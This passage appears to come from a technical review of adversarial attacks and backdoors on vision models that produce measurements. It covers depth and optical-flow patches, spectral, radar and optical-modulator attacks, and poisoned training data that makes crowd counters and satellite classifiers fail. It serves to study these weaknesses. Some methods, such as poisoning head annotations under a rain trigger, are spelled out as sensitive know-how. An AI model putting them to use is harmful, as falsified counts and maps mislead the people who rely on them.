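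The attack devised by He and colleagues is a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover, which turns headlights and bright reflections into streaks. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, it made vehicles appear up to 32% nearer or 36% farther away. The attacker chooses the scratch using only the outputs of a substitute model, not its gradients, and can't adjust it afterwards. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto an object and tested each candidate pattern in the real scene. Parts of the object vanished from the depth map.

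Digital attacks also target newer models. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tests a defence for depth estimates built on DINOv2, a large general-purpose image encoder, against ten steps of projected gradient descent that change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels. *BadDepth* (2025) plants a backdoor in monocular depth models. False depths could also weaken checks on other measurements, since *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* (2019) relies on depth maps to detect tampered crowd counts.

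### Two cameras

Stereo depth has a geometric basis, so it might seem safer. But the software still has to decide which point in one image matches which point in the other, and an attacker can cause false matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) does this with two bright lights. If the lights are a distance $D$ apart and $z$ from the cameras, and the software matches one light in the left image with the other in the right, the disparity can grow from $fb/z$ to $f(b+D)/z$. The false depth is then

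$$Z' = \frac{z\,b}{b+D}$$

With cameras 12 cm apart and lights 1 m apart at a distance of 4 m, this gives 0.43 m, the value that *DoubleStar* reports for this case. In a test, a flying drone 7 m away detected an obstacle at 1 m and braked. The attack is a real threat to the measurement, but it exploits the matching of bright spots and needs no special sensitivity to small changes.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, attacked five stereo networks with a texture that covers a whole car. They criticise earlier attacks for pushing a car's depth towards infinity, which leaves a car-shaped hole in the map. Their "merging attack" instead matches the average depths of the car's upper and lower parts to those of the background beside each. They rendered the textured car separately for each camera so that its disparity stayed realistic.

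On a score for how much the car stands out, an unaltered car got between 0.57 and 0.79, depending on the network, and a car with a random texture got almost the same. Two earlier patches lowered the score to between 0.41 and 0.61, and the new texture lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.08. The random texture is a useful control because it shows that an unusual paint job isn't enough to hide the car. The score isn't in metres, so it doesn't show how far the car appeared to move.

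The evidence on transfer is less favourable to the attacker. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches optimised pixel by pixel against four stages of stereo matching and found that the patches transferred poorly between network designs. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that an earlier patch, once printed, failed against both the network RAFT-Stereo and a commercial RealSense depth camera. The paper optimises the spacing of its own pattern together with the content, and claims success against RAFT-Stereo both digitally and in print.

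A time-of-flight sensor measures how long its own light takes to return, so it doesn't need matching. A search of one preprint server found no adversarial attack on such a sensor.

### A patch that disturbs motion elsewhere

Optical flow also depends on matching, but between two moments instead of two cameras. For each pixel, the software estimates a horizontal shift $u$ and a vertical shift $v$. The usual error measure is the endpoint error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true arrows:

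$$\text{EPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{(u_i-u_i^*)^2+(v_i-v_i^*)^2}$$

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, pasted a circular patch at the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen, so the correct flow on the patch is zero. They optimised each patch to reverse the flow the network had predicted without the patch. This didn't require the true flow, so they could use about 32,000 unlabelled frames. The table shows the endpoint error, in pixels, on street scenes.

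| Network | No patch | Patch 25 pixels wide (0.1% of image) | Patch 102 pixels wide (2.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 82.41 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 38.57 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.22 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.86 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.73 |

A patch covering about 0.5% of the image could disturb the flow estimated by FlowNetC and FlowNet2 in up to half of the image. The errors were nearly as large when Ranjan and colleagues left the patch area out of the calculation, so they were mostly outside the patch. The other three networks, which estimate motion on a small version of the image and then refine it at larger sizes, were hardly affected.

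The group also optimised one patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on two classical methods, which use no neural network to estimate flow. EpicFlow's error rose from 4.52 to 4.66 pixels, and LDOF's stayed at about 9.2. The group calls classical methods robust, but it never optimised a patch against them. Like the early MRI comparisons, this test shows only that a patch made for networks does not transfer to them.

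A printed copy of this patch also disrupted FlowNetC's flow estimates in video recordings, whether or not the camera moved. The effect vanished when a person covered the patch. The group shows this in images but reports no error measurements.

### Tracing the weakness to repeated patterns

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) found that Ranjan and colleagues' 2019 test had mistakenly scaled the images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from their training images. With the correct scaling, the error with the 102-pixel patch in its most harmful position fell from 94.51 to 52.66 pixels for FlowNetC and from 27.59 to 12.40 pixels for FlowNet2. FlowNetC was still vulnerable, but FlowNet2 no longer seemed to be.

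They then looked for the cause inside FlowNetC, which has a correlation layer that compares features of the two frames to find matching points. With an adversarial patch, the network's error was 25.95 pixels. The group then replaced the output of one part of the network at a time with that part's output for a patch of random noise. The error fell to 12.67 pixels when they replaced the output of the correlation layer, but replacing the output of a branch that bypasses this layer didn't help.

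The patches contain repeated patterns, and each repetition looks like a possible match. FlowNetC compares features that each cover only 31 by 31 pixels, so a feature inside the patch contains nothing to show which repetition is correct. This is a form of the aperture problem, known long before neural networks, in which motion seen through a small window can be ambiguous. Features in PWC-Net and the newer RAFT cover 631 and 106 pixels in each direction, respectively, and usually include some of the patch's surroundings.

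If this explanation is right, an attacker shouldn't need an optimiser. The group drew a disc of thin black and white stripes and compared it with the optimised patches, again at a width of 102 pixels and in the worst position.

| Network | No patch | Optimised patch | Striped disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
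| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |

The stripes harmed FlowNetC almost as much as the optimised patch did. They harmed FlowNet2 much more than the patch, so the optimiser had not found the worst case for that network, and the low error of 12.40 under the patch overstated the network's robustness.

Finally, the group changed the networks. A deeper version of FlowNetC, whose features cover 103 by 103 pixels, had an error of only 13.08 with the striped disc. It was also more accurate without a patch, though it was trained with a better procedure too. When the group gave RAFT FlowNetC's shallow encoder and removed a second encoder, RAFT's error with the disc rose from 8.69 to 19.12. The two experiments are strong evidence that this attack exploits a specific design flaw that engineers can fix.

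### Forcing any motion map

The fix does not protect against small changes to the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues used signed gradient steps of 0.002, with a budget of 0.02, to push the predicted flow towards a chosen map. They made street scenes produce the flow of a different street and a map showing the number 42. In a check on ten pairs of frames, the result was closer to the chosen flow than to the true one, which supports the claim that the attack can control the predicted flow but doesn't mean the match was exact.

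Universal perturbations with the same budget had little effect, so the group concluded that flow networks are safe as long as the attacker can't access the image stream. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because the search for universal perturbations used only five gradient steps at a time.

### Comparing networks under one limit

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, wanted an attack strong enough to compare networks fairly. Their Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack changes both frames, by $\delta_t$ and $\delta_{t+1}$, and limits the Euclidean size of the two changes together:

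$$\min_{\delta_t,\,\delta_{t+1}} \text{EPE}(\check f, f^{\,t}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(\delta_t, \delta_{t+1})\|_2 \le \epsilon_2\sqrt{2IC}$$

Here $\check f$ is the flow under attack, $f^{\,t}$ is the target, $I$ is the number of pixels and $C$ the number of colour channels. The square root makes the limit independent of image size. At $\epsilon_2 = 0.005$, the root-mean-square change is 0.5% of the colour range, or 1.3 grey levels. The attack adds a steep penalty to the objective when the perturbation exceeds the limit, and its optimiser estimates the objective's curvature as well as its slope.

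The usual target is zero flow, a scene in which nothing moves. On street scenes, RAFT's flow vectors averaged 32.37 pixels in length before the attack. At $\epsilon_2 = 0.005$, the strongest version of the attack reduced this to 3.54 pixels, a drop of nearly 90%. It also came closer to the target than the signed-gradient method on every network and at every perturbation size tested.

To rank the networks, Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far, in pixels, the attack moved each network's predicted flow from its clean value, and plotted this against the network's usual accuracy. The attack moved the flow most for RAFT and GMA, the most accurate of the five networks, and least for SpyNet, the least accurate. The group concluded that accuracy and robustness trade off against each other.

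A weakness of the ranking is that an attack that erases motion can shift a network's output only by about as much motion as the network originally detected, and SpyNet detects much less than RAFT. The next table therefore gives the share of motion erased. Only RAFT's starting value was measured directly. The others are rough estimates, each the sum of the motion left after a weak universal attack and the shift caused by a similar attack. For RAFT, this sum is 32.1 pixels, close to the measured value.

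| Network | Average motion before | Average motion after | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | about 16 pixels | 4.54 pixels | 72% |
| PWC-Net | about 22 pixels | 4.28 pixels | 81% |
| FlowNet2 | about 24 pixels | 3.22 pixels | 86% |
| GMA | about 31 pixels | 3.59 pixels | 88% |
| RAFT | 32.4 pixels | 3.76 pixels | 88% |

The accurate networks still do worst, but the gap is much smaller. The attack shifted RAFT's flow more than twice as far as SpyNet's in pixels, but it erased most of the motion in both. In the striped-disc test, RAFT was the most accurate network and had one of the smallest increases in error, so a network can resist one kind of attack and fail against another.

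Schmalfuss and colleagues also computed universal patterns on one set of street scenes and tested them on another. At the same limit of 0.005, the patterns moved the flow of the networks they were made on by 2.25 to 3.81 pixels. These shifts are small next to RAFT's 32 pixels of motion, but about three times the average shift from the 2019 patch attack in the same comparison. The pattern made on SpyNet moved the flow of all five networks by about 2 to 3 pixels. The patterns made on RAFT and GMA strongly affected those two networks but moved the flow of the others by at most 1.2 pixels.

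The group reports no control with random noise of the same size as the attack. Ordinary noise can also cause errors, since Schrodi and colleagues found that strong noise, frost and snow all caused severe errors in flow networks.

### Measuring the speed of a fluid

All these attacks changed the flow map itself, and none converted the resulting error from pixels per frame into a physical speed. Particle image velocimetry measures physical speed. Researchers add tiny particles to a liquid or gas, photograph them twice and calculate the speed from how far they move. If each pixel covers 10 µm and the photographs are one millisecond apart, an error of 3.5 pixels becomes an error of 35 mm per second.

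A search of one preprint server found no adversarial attack on particle image velocimetry. *A robust single-pixel particle image velocimetry based on fully convolutional networks* (2021) tests its network on poor images instead, including dark pictures of water in an irrigation dripper. The attack methods for optical flow should carry over, because velocimetry networks also turn two images into a map of shifts. Particle images could even be easy to attack, since they contain many nearly identical dots and therefore many plausible false matches. However, a fluid's motion must obey physical laws such as conservation of mass, so a researcher could reject a map that violates them.

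## Attacks on spectral and radar images of the Earth

Physical laws also restrict what an image of the Earth's surface can contain. A hyperspectral camera on an aircraft or satellite splits the light from each patch of ground into as many as several hundred narrow wavelength bands, many outside the visible range. Software corrects for sunlight and air, then stores each pixel's spectrum, which is the share of light that the ground reflects in each band. Green leaves might reflect 5% of red light and 50% of near-infrared light, while the share reflected by dry soil changes more gradually from band to band.

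A classifier gives each pixel a land-cover label, from which software can calculate the area of each class. Unmixing estimates how much of each material a pixel contains. In the simplest model, the pixel's spectrum $x$ is a weighted average of the spectra $s_k$ of pure materials:

$$x = \sum_k a_k s_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k a_k = 1$$

Here $a_k$ is the fraction of the pixel that material $k$ covers. An anomaly detector scores how much each pixel differs from its surroundings, without needing a list of materials.

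### Could the altered spectrum exist?

Reflectance can't be negative, and on an ordinary surface it doesn't exceed 1. It also changes smoothly between neighbouring bands, because most materials absorb light over ranges much wider than one band. An attack that changes every band separately can produce a jagged spectrum while keeping reflectance between 0 and 1. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacked spectra as non-smooth and reports that perturbations can distort or even erase the features that distinguish materials. A laboratory could search for jagged spectra, though slight jaggedness may look like sensor noise.

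Other attacks produce smooth spectra. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) gives an example of a cancer pixel whose spectrum moves towards that of normal tissue without becoming jagged. For land cover, Lin, Young and Benediktsson (2026), in *Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, describe an earlier method that keeps the result physically consistent by perturbing the material fractions instead of the separate bands. The method is still meant to change a classifier's label.

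If the fractions themselves were the target, a check for plausible spectra might not help at all. Suppose a pixel contains two materials whose spectra differ by 0.05 in each of 200 bands. With $d = s_1 - s_2$, the least-squares estimate of the first fraction is

$$a_1 = \frac{(x - s_2)\cdot d}{\|d\|_2^2}$$

Changing every band by 0.004, with the signs chosen to shift this fraction most, moves it by 0.004/0.05, or 8 percentage points. With random signs, the typical shift is only 0.6 points. The worst altered spectrum is exactly that of a real pixel with 8 points more of the first material, so nobody could reject it as impossible. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean norm of the change, the worst altered spectrum matches a real mixture for any two materials, because the gradient of $a_1$ always points along $d$.

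### A benchmark for unknown networks

Most attacks on satellite and aerial images target labels. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) presented *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* as the first study on the subject, although later work credits a 2018 paper. In their opening example, the attack changed a network's label for an image from aeroplane (99.81% confidence) to beach (99.87%).

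Most of these early attacks required the target's weights. Xu and Ghamisi (2022) built a black-box benchmark, UAE-RS, in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. They call its images "universal" because the same altered image fools many networks, though each image has its own perturbation.

The method relies on the observation that the first layers of different networks respond to similar details. The attacker averages ten training images, usually from different classes, into a blurred mixture. The attack then changes the target image so that its early features in a substitute network resemble those of the mixture, while pushing that network away from the right label. In one test, attacking the label alone fooled an unseen network on 31.7% of images. Adding the feature term raised this to 64.6%, and keeping momentum between steps raised it to 70.9%.

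For the scene images in the benchmark, Xu and Ghamisi used a variant that stitches strips of the ten images together instead of averaging them. The next table leaves out the two substitute networks because the attacker had their weights. It reports accuracy for scene classification, which gives one label to a whole image, and F1 scores averaged over the classes for segmentation, which labels every pixel.

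| Task and dataset | Networks | Clean score | Score under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, UC Merced | 15 | 90.3–97.9 | 17.1–40.8 | 56.4–79.9 |
| Scenes, AID | 15 | 88.3–96.3 | 6.2–23.5 | 69.5–86.7 |
| Segmentation, Vaihingen | 13 | 69.5–84.4 | 14.6–47.8 | 33.4–69.8 |
| Segmentation, Zurich | 13 | 66.3–82.5 | 32.3–67.3 | 12.0–40.0 |

The attack took five steps of size 1, but the paper doesn't give the intensity scale. If the unit is one grey level out of 255, no pixel changed by more than 5 levels.

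Xu and Ghamisi's figures only partly support their conclusion that deeper networks resist attacks better, as do segmentation networks that use the context of the whole image. On AID, AlexNet, the shallowest network, lost 71.5 points, while the much deeper DenseNet201 lost 86.7. PSPNet, a segmentation network that pools information from the whole image, lost 61.7 points on Vaihingen and 12.2 on Zurich. Each segmentation test used only five images, so differences between networks may partly reflect the particular scenes.

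The segmentation results are intermediate attacks on land-cover area. One network labeled most pixels as low vegetation in the altered Vaihingen images and most as buildings in the altered Zurich images. The areas of these classes must have been badly wrong, but the paper doesn't calculate them.

### Patterns computed on everyday photographs

Many remote-sensing groups take a public network trained on everyday photographs and retrain only its last layers. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* that an attacker can target the retrained network using only the public one. The attacker needs no satellite images and, unlike someone planting a backdoor, no access to training.

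One attack targets 12 units with strongly related outputs near the end of a public network. Researchers used 5,000 everyday photographs to compute a single pattern that drives those outputs far above their normal values while changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 grey levels. Adding patterns made this way to the UC Merced aerial images lowered the average accuracy of a retrained ResNet18 from 93.2% to 11.5%, and that of VGG11, the most resistant of four networks, from 90.8% to 28.3%. Targeting a single random unit instead lowered ResNet18's accuracy to 18.3%.

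The group had retrained only the last layer of each ResNet and the last three of each VGG network, so the attacker knew nearly all the weights, which made these networks easier to attack. The patterns were less effective on other designs. Those made on ResNet18 lowered EfficientNet-B0 from 90.3% to 41.4% and MobileNet from 93.8% to 58.9%.

Newer attacks target models that answer questions about an image in words. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alters one satellite image so that its features move towards those of another and the model describes the second scene. The method needs only public image encoders and also works against models built for remote sensing. A false description could include a false count of ships or buildings, but the attack aims to change the general content of the answer, not to produce a chosen number.

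### Hiding objects from unknown detectors

An anomaly detector can reveal aircraft at an airport because their spectra differ from those of the ground around them. Lin and colleagues tried to hide such objects without knowing which detector an observer would use. An ordinary gradient attack doesn't suit this task because most neural detectors refit their weights to each new image, so there is no fixed network to attack, and other detectors use no network.

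The group instead changed the image itself. In simplified form, it looked for a perturbation $P$ of the image $Y$ that minimises

$$\|P\|_2 + R(P) + \lambda_1 V(Y+P) - \lambda_2 T(Y+P), \qquad 0 \le Y+P \le 1$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small overall, and $R$ keeps it smooth across pixels and bands so that it doesn't resemble noise. $V$ measures differences between neighbouring pixels, with extra weight on pixels far from the average spectrum. Reducing $V$ blends the objects into the background. $T$ measures the part of the image that the few main spectral patterns can't explain, and increasing $T$ creates false anomalies elsewhere. The perturbation has no fixed budget, and the group acknowledges that the changes are visible.

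The group used one perturbation per scene against ten detectors. Over five scenes, the average area under the curve fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5, so the attack removed about a third of the detectors' advantage over guessing, though the group describes the drop as about 16%. The score of SuperRPCA, which uses no neural network, fell from 0.94 to 0.70. The score of GTHAD, a transformer, fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, and rose slightly on one scene.

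The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed.

| Method | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Blending and false anomalies, without smoothness | 43.5% |
| Smoothness and blending | 11.2% |
| Smoothness and false anomalies | 0.3% |
| All three | 16.3% |
| All three, then noise removal by the observer | 26.4% |

Blending accounts for most of the attack's effect, which also explains why the attack succeeds across detectors. All ten flag pixels that stand out, and the attack reduces that contrast in the data. This is closer to camouflage than to exploiting a network's high gain, so it provides little evidence about sensitivity to tiny input changes.

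The last row shows a larger drop after noise removal, but most of the increase comes from a single scene, where the drop grew from 10.8% to 53.1%. On two of the other scenes it shrank slightly. The group reports no test of the detectors on clean images after noise removal, so the noise filter itself may have erased some small objects.

The attack still causes drops of around 15% when it is misaligned by one pixel in any direction. The group imagines a ground station transmitting the signal towards the camera, but tested the attack only on stored images. A transmitter can only add light to a pixel, while the formula allows $P$ to be negative.

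### Hardened networks and land-cover areas

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects hyperspectral classifiers. They trained six networks with and without it on each of four datasets, then attacked them with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in all 24 comparisons, by 1.3 to 20.5 percentage points. The table gives the results for a scene of Houston.

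| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DilatedFCN | 92.5% | 42.1% | 48.0% |
| SSFCN | 96.9% | 12.7% | 31.7% |
| SpaFCN | 96.4% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| SACNet | 96.7% | 76.8% | 82.5% |
| RCCA | 98.3% | 59.7% | 65.4% |
| S³ANet | 99.5% | 71.3% | 79.4% |

The choice of network mattered more than the training here. SACNet, which was designed to resist attacks, did better with ordinary training than the first three networks did with adversarial training. The results also depended on the attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 83.9% accuracy on the Houston dataset under one common attack, but only 27.5% under AutoAttack.

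A method designed for radar and ordinary optical images did worse than plain adversarial training. It trains a network first on clean images, then on clean and attacked images together. On the Houston dataset, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 95.8% accurate on clean images but 6.2% accurate under projected gradient descent, compared with 34.2% after plain adversarial training.

Adversarial training also left the remaining errors concentrated in one class. In a scene of Pavia, pixels from many classes were misclassified as meadow, and in one of Salinas they were misclassified as a type of vineyard. In two sets of ordinary satellite images, the errors were spread more evenly.

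Concentrated labeling errors distort area measurements because they don't cancel. Suppose a region has ten classes of 100 hectares each. If a fifth of every class is mislabeled and the errors are spread evenly, each class loses 20 hectares and gains 20, so all the measured areas stay correct. If nine classes each lose 20 hectares to the tenth, meadow, and no meadow pixels are mislabeled, the measured meadow area grows from 100 to 280 hectares. Zhang and colleagues propose two training methods to reduce this concentration, but they evaluate them by accuracy, not area.

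### Radar images and their grain

A synthetic-aperture radar sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into one sharp image. Each pixel records the echo's strength and phase. Software uses the strength to map land cover, recognise vehicles or estimate forest biomass, and compares the phases from two passes to measure height or ground movement.

A pixel usually covers many small reflectors, such as stones or leaves. Their echoes arrive with different phases $\phi_k$ and partly cancel, so the brightness is

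$$I = \Big|\sum_k b_k e^{i\phi_k}\Big|^2$$

where $b_k$ is the strength of one echo. Even a uniform field therefore looks grainy. This grain, known as speckle, is proportional to the average brightness. In an unaveraged image, a field with a mean brightness of 0.2 varies by about 0.2 from pixel to pixel, while a calm lake with a mean of 0.002 varies by only 0.002.

Independent pixel noise ignores this pattern. An attack that may add 0.004 to any pixel can triple the average brightness of the lake but changes that of the field by only 2%. A more realistic attack multiplies each pixel by $1 + \delta_i$, with $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. To first order, it can then change a model's output by at most

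$$\epsilon \sum_i I_i\,|g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the model's sensitivity to pixel $i$. Dark pixels contribute little, and bright ones can hide larger changes. Real speckle also often extends over neighbouring pixels, so a convincing imitation can't choose every pixel independently. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) cites a method called the Speckle Variant Attack, which aims to transfer between networks that recognise targets.

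Operators routinely average neighbouring pixels or repeated passes to suppress speckle, which could weaken such an attack as well.

The attacker would still have to edit the image, and *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) calls breaking into a radar system to do this "hardly feasible". *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) instead calculates where to place a few reflecting objects near a vehicle so that the classifier mistakes it for something else. The objects change the scene itself, and the radar records it correctly. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) returns to editing the image, warping it with larger changes allowed in the background than on the target, but describes attacks that suit the special properties of radar images as an open problem.

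These radar attacks all target labels. None of the optical, hyperspectral or radar studies above tested an attack on a map of biomass, canopy height, surface temperature or material fractions. Averaging many pixels would not protect a biomass map from an attack that slightly brightened all of them, and the change would be hard to distinguish from a small calibration error.

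## Attacks through light, optics and training data

The LED that faked a pulse and the printed patches that disturbed motion maps changed the scene, not the stored image. An attacker can also change the light inside the camera, a model's training data, or the model itself.

### A phase pattern inside the camera

In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) fooled image classifiers by placing a spatial light modulator in the Fourier plane of a camera. The modulator is a small computer-controlled panel that can delay light by a different amount at each point. The Fourier plane lies behind the lens, where light is sorted by spatial frequency, with light from coarse structures passing near the centre and light from fine detail further out.

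If $\phi(u)$ is the delay at point $u$ of this plane, expressed as a phase, the recorded image is

$$X = |h|^2 * X_{\text{img}}, \qquad h = \mathcal{F}\big(e^{i\phi(u)}\big)$$

Here $X_{\text{img}}$ is the image that enters the modulator stage, $\mathcal{F}$ is a Fourier transform over the lens opening, and $*$ is convolution. The term $|h|^2$ is the small spot into which the camera spreads each point of light.

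The sensor records only brightness, so the phase change appears in the picture only as a change in the shape of the spot. An attacker using this method faces restrictions that one who edits pixels does not. In this model the spot is the same across the whole picture, so the attacker can't treat one object differently from its neighbour. The modulator also only delays light, so it can't change the total brightness, and in an otherwise perfect lens no pattern can raise the contrast of any detail.

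To compute the pattern, Kim and colleagues minimised

$$\lambda\,\|X_\phi - X\|_2 - \text{loss}(y, f(X_\phi))$$

where $X_\phi$ is the image with the pattern, $y$ is the correct label and $f$ is the classifier. They started with $\lambda = 0.01$, which keeps the image close to the original, and took up to 150 gradient steps. If the classifier was still right, they divided $\lambda$ by ten and tried again, down to a minimum of one millionth. The attack needs the classifier's weights and a new pattern for every object.

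They first simulated the camera with 1,000 photographs. The random patterns in the table degraded the images about as much as the optimised ones.

| Classifier | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89.6% | 89.4% | 33.4% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 26.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 32.3% |

The average PSNR for ResNet50 was 34 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 5 grey levels. Patterns made for one classifier lowered the accuracy of the others by at most 6 percentage points.

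In the laboratory, the group put ten real objects, such as a ruler and a syringe, about a metre from the camera. ResNet50 and VGG16 recognised all ten without the pattern but none with it. Defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration that degraded the images by a similar amount caused no errors in ResNet50 and one in VGG16. The attack needed phases of only about ±0.5 radians, compared with ±3 radians for these ordinary lens faults.

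The attack succeeded on all ten objects in the laboratory, which probably overstates its effectiveness. In the simulation, it fooled ResNet50 on about 63% of the images that the network had classified correctly. At that rate, it would succeed on all ten objects less than 1% of the time, so they were probably easier targets than the photographs. In one example, ResNet50's confidence before any distortion was only 30.7%.

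### What a modulator could do in a microscope

This is a label attack on photographs of household objects. Kim and colleagues note that some biomedical instruments already contain modulators, for example to correct aberrations or image the phase of thin specimens. An attacker who took over the computer controlling the modulator would not need to touch the optics. Kim and colleagues did not test a microscope, so what follows is inference.

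A specimen on a slide doesn't move, so an attacker has time to compute a pattern for it. Under the simple model above, an attack on a fluorescence microscope would leave the total brightness unchanged, so a measurement of total fluorescence should stay accurate. But a wider spot could still make two neighbouring cells appear as one and lower a cell count. Some microscopes estimate a molecule's depth from the shape of its spot, so changing that shape would directly cause an error in the depth.

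Phase microscopes could be easier to corrupt, because the modulator can be part of the measurement. In one common procedure, the instrument records four images, $I_0$ to $I_3$, and shifts the phase of a reference wave by 90° between them. Software then calculates the specimen's phase from

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{I_3 - I_1}{I_0 - I_2}$$

If an attacker makes the modulator shift the phase by 80° each time, a cell whose true phase is 90° ahead of the background appears 98.7° ahead. At a wavelength of 600 nanometres, its optical thickness comes out as 164 nanometres instead of 150, an error of nearly 10%. This attack needs no neural network or optimisation, but calibration with a known object would reveal it.

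### Teaching a model to miscount

To plant a backdoor in a crowd counter, an attacker has to link a trigger to a wrong density map, rather than to a wrong label as in a classifier. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022), Sun, Zhou and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter some of the training images and the files that list each head's position, but can't interfere with the training process.

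The attacker blends a picture of rain into each chosen image, with 30% of the brightness from the rain and 70% from the original. To teach the model to undercount, the attacker then deletes heads at random from the list until, for example, only a fifth are left. To make it overcount slightly, the attacker adds false heads near real ones. For counts of twice the true value or more, multiplying the density map works better. The model learns to miscount when an image contains the rain pattern and to count normally otherwise.

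The table shows the average ratio of estimated to true count on street scenes from Shanghai. The attacker altered 10% of the training images and aimed for either 0.2 or 3 times the true count. The first column of results is a control, in which networks trained on clean data received images with the rain pattern.

| Network | Clean training, rain | Target 0.2, clean images | Target 0.2, rain | Target 3, clean images | Target 3, rain |
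|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| BL | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 2.56 |
| CAN | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 3.05 |
| SFANet | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| KDMG | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 2.48 |

(The printed formula for the triggered ratio also divides by the target, but the paper's discussion of these numbers only makes sense without that division.)

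In this number attack, the attacker chooses the approximate size of the error in advance. The scenes contain 124 people on average, so a ratio of 0.24 would give a count of about 30 for an average scene, an error of 94. Altering only 5% of the training images still brought the ratio down to between 0.23 and 0.44. When Sun and colleagues added rain to training images but left the head counts correct, all five networks counted rainy scenes to within about 6% on average, so the false counts caused the damage.

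Liu and colleagues' patches could hardly lower a count, but the rain pattern covers the whole picture. Sun and colleagues also found that it was generally easier to train a model to undercount than to overcount. Triggers of 5 by 5 pixels, which are large enough to attack many classifiers, had little effect here.

The backdoor may be easier to notice than the clean ratios suggest, because large errors in opposite directions can still average to a ratio near 1. In a test of a defence, Sun and colleagues reported an average error of 92 people for a backdoored CSRNet on clean images of denser crowds. Liu and colleagues reported 67 for an ordinary CSRNet, apparently on the same images. Differences in training might explain part of the gap, but a buyer who checked the absolute error could become suspicious. SFANet's clean ratio of 1.23 would also be a warning.

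The attacker also has to get the trigger into the picture at measurement time. Sun and colleagues blended it in digitally and did not test real rain. If real rain activated the backdoor, the count would fall sharply in every shower and someone would probably investigate. In *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) propose creating a trigger for classifiers by disturbing the connection between the image sensor and the processor. This avoids the changes in size and position that affect a mark in the scene.

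Few other backdoors target continuous outputs. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) studies a backdoor in models that predict where a person will look and for how long, and describes such outputs as unexplored in earlier backdoor research.

### A trigger in the coarse structure of a satellite image

The first backdoor for satellite images, by Brewer and colleagues, used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, and *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) notes that it worked on images of land use and road quality. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, wanted a trigger that was harder to see. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version $x_{\text{app}}$ and the fine details. The attacker blends only the coarse version with that of a trigger image $\tilde x$,

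$$x'_{\text{app}} = 0.6\,x_{\text{app}} + 0.4\,\tilde x_{\text{app}}$$

and then puts the original details back. The trigger image is a blurred mixture of ten pictures, like the one Xu and Ghamisi used.

The group altered 30% of the training images and moved each label to the next class in the list. The table gives accuracy for scene labels and F1 scores for land-cover maps. The last column is the share of scenes or pixels that the network misclassified when the trigger was present.

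| Task and network | Clean training, clean images | Backdoored, clean images | Wrong with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, UC Merced, ResNet18 | 95.7 | 92.2 | 73.3% |
| Scenes, AID, ResNet18 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 96.2% |
| Land cover, Vaihingen, U-Net | 83.0 | 81.1 | 85.9% |
| Land cover, Zurich, U-Net | 77.1 | 75.2 | 87.4% |

Small triggers failed on maps here too. A white pattern made ResNet18 misclassify 92.5% of the AID scenes, but U-Net misclassified only 17.0% of the Vaihingen pixels, about as many as an ordinary network might. The output for each pixel depends mostly on its surroundings, so a distant mark has little effect on it.

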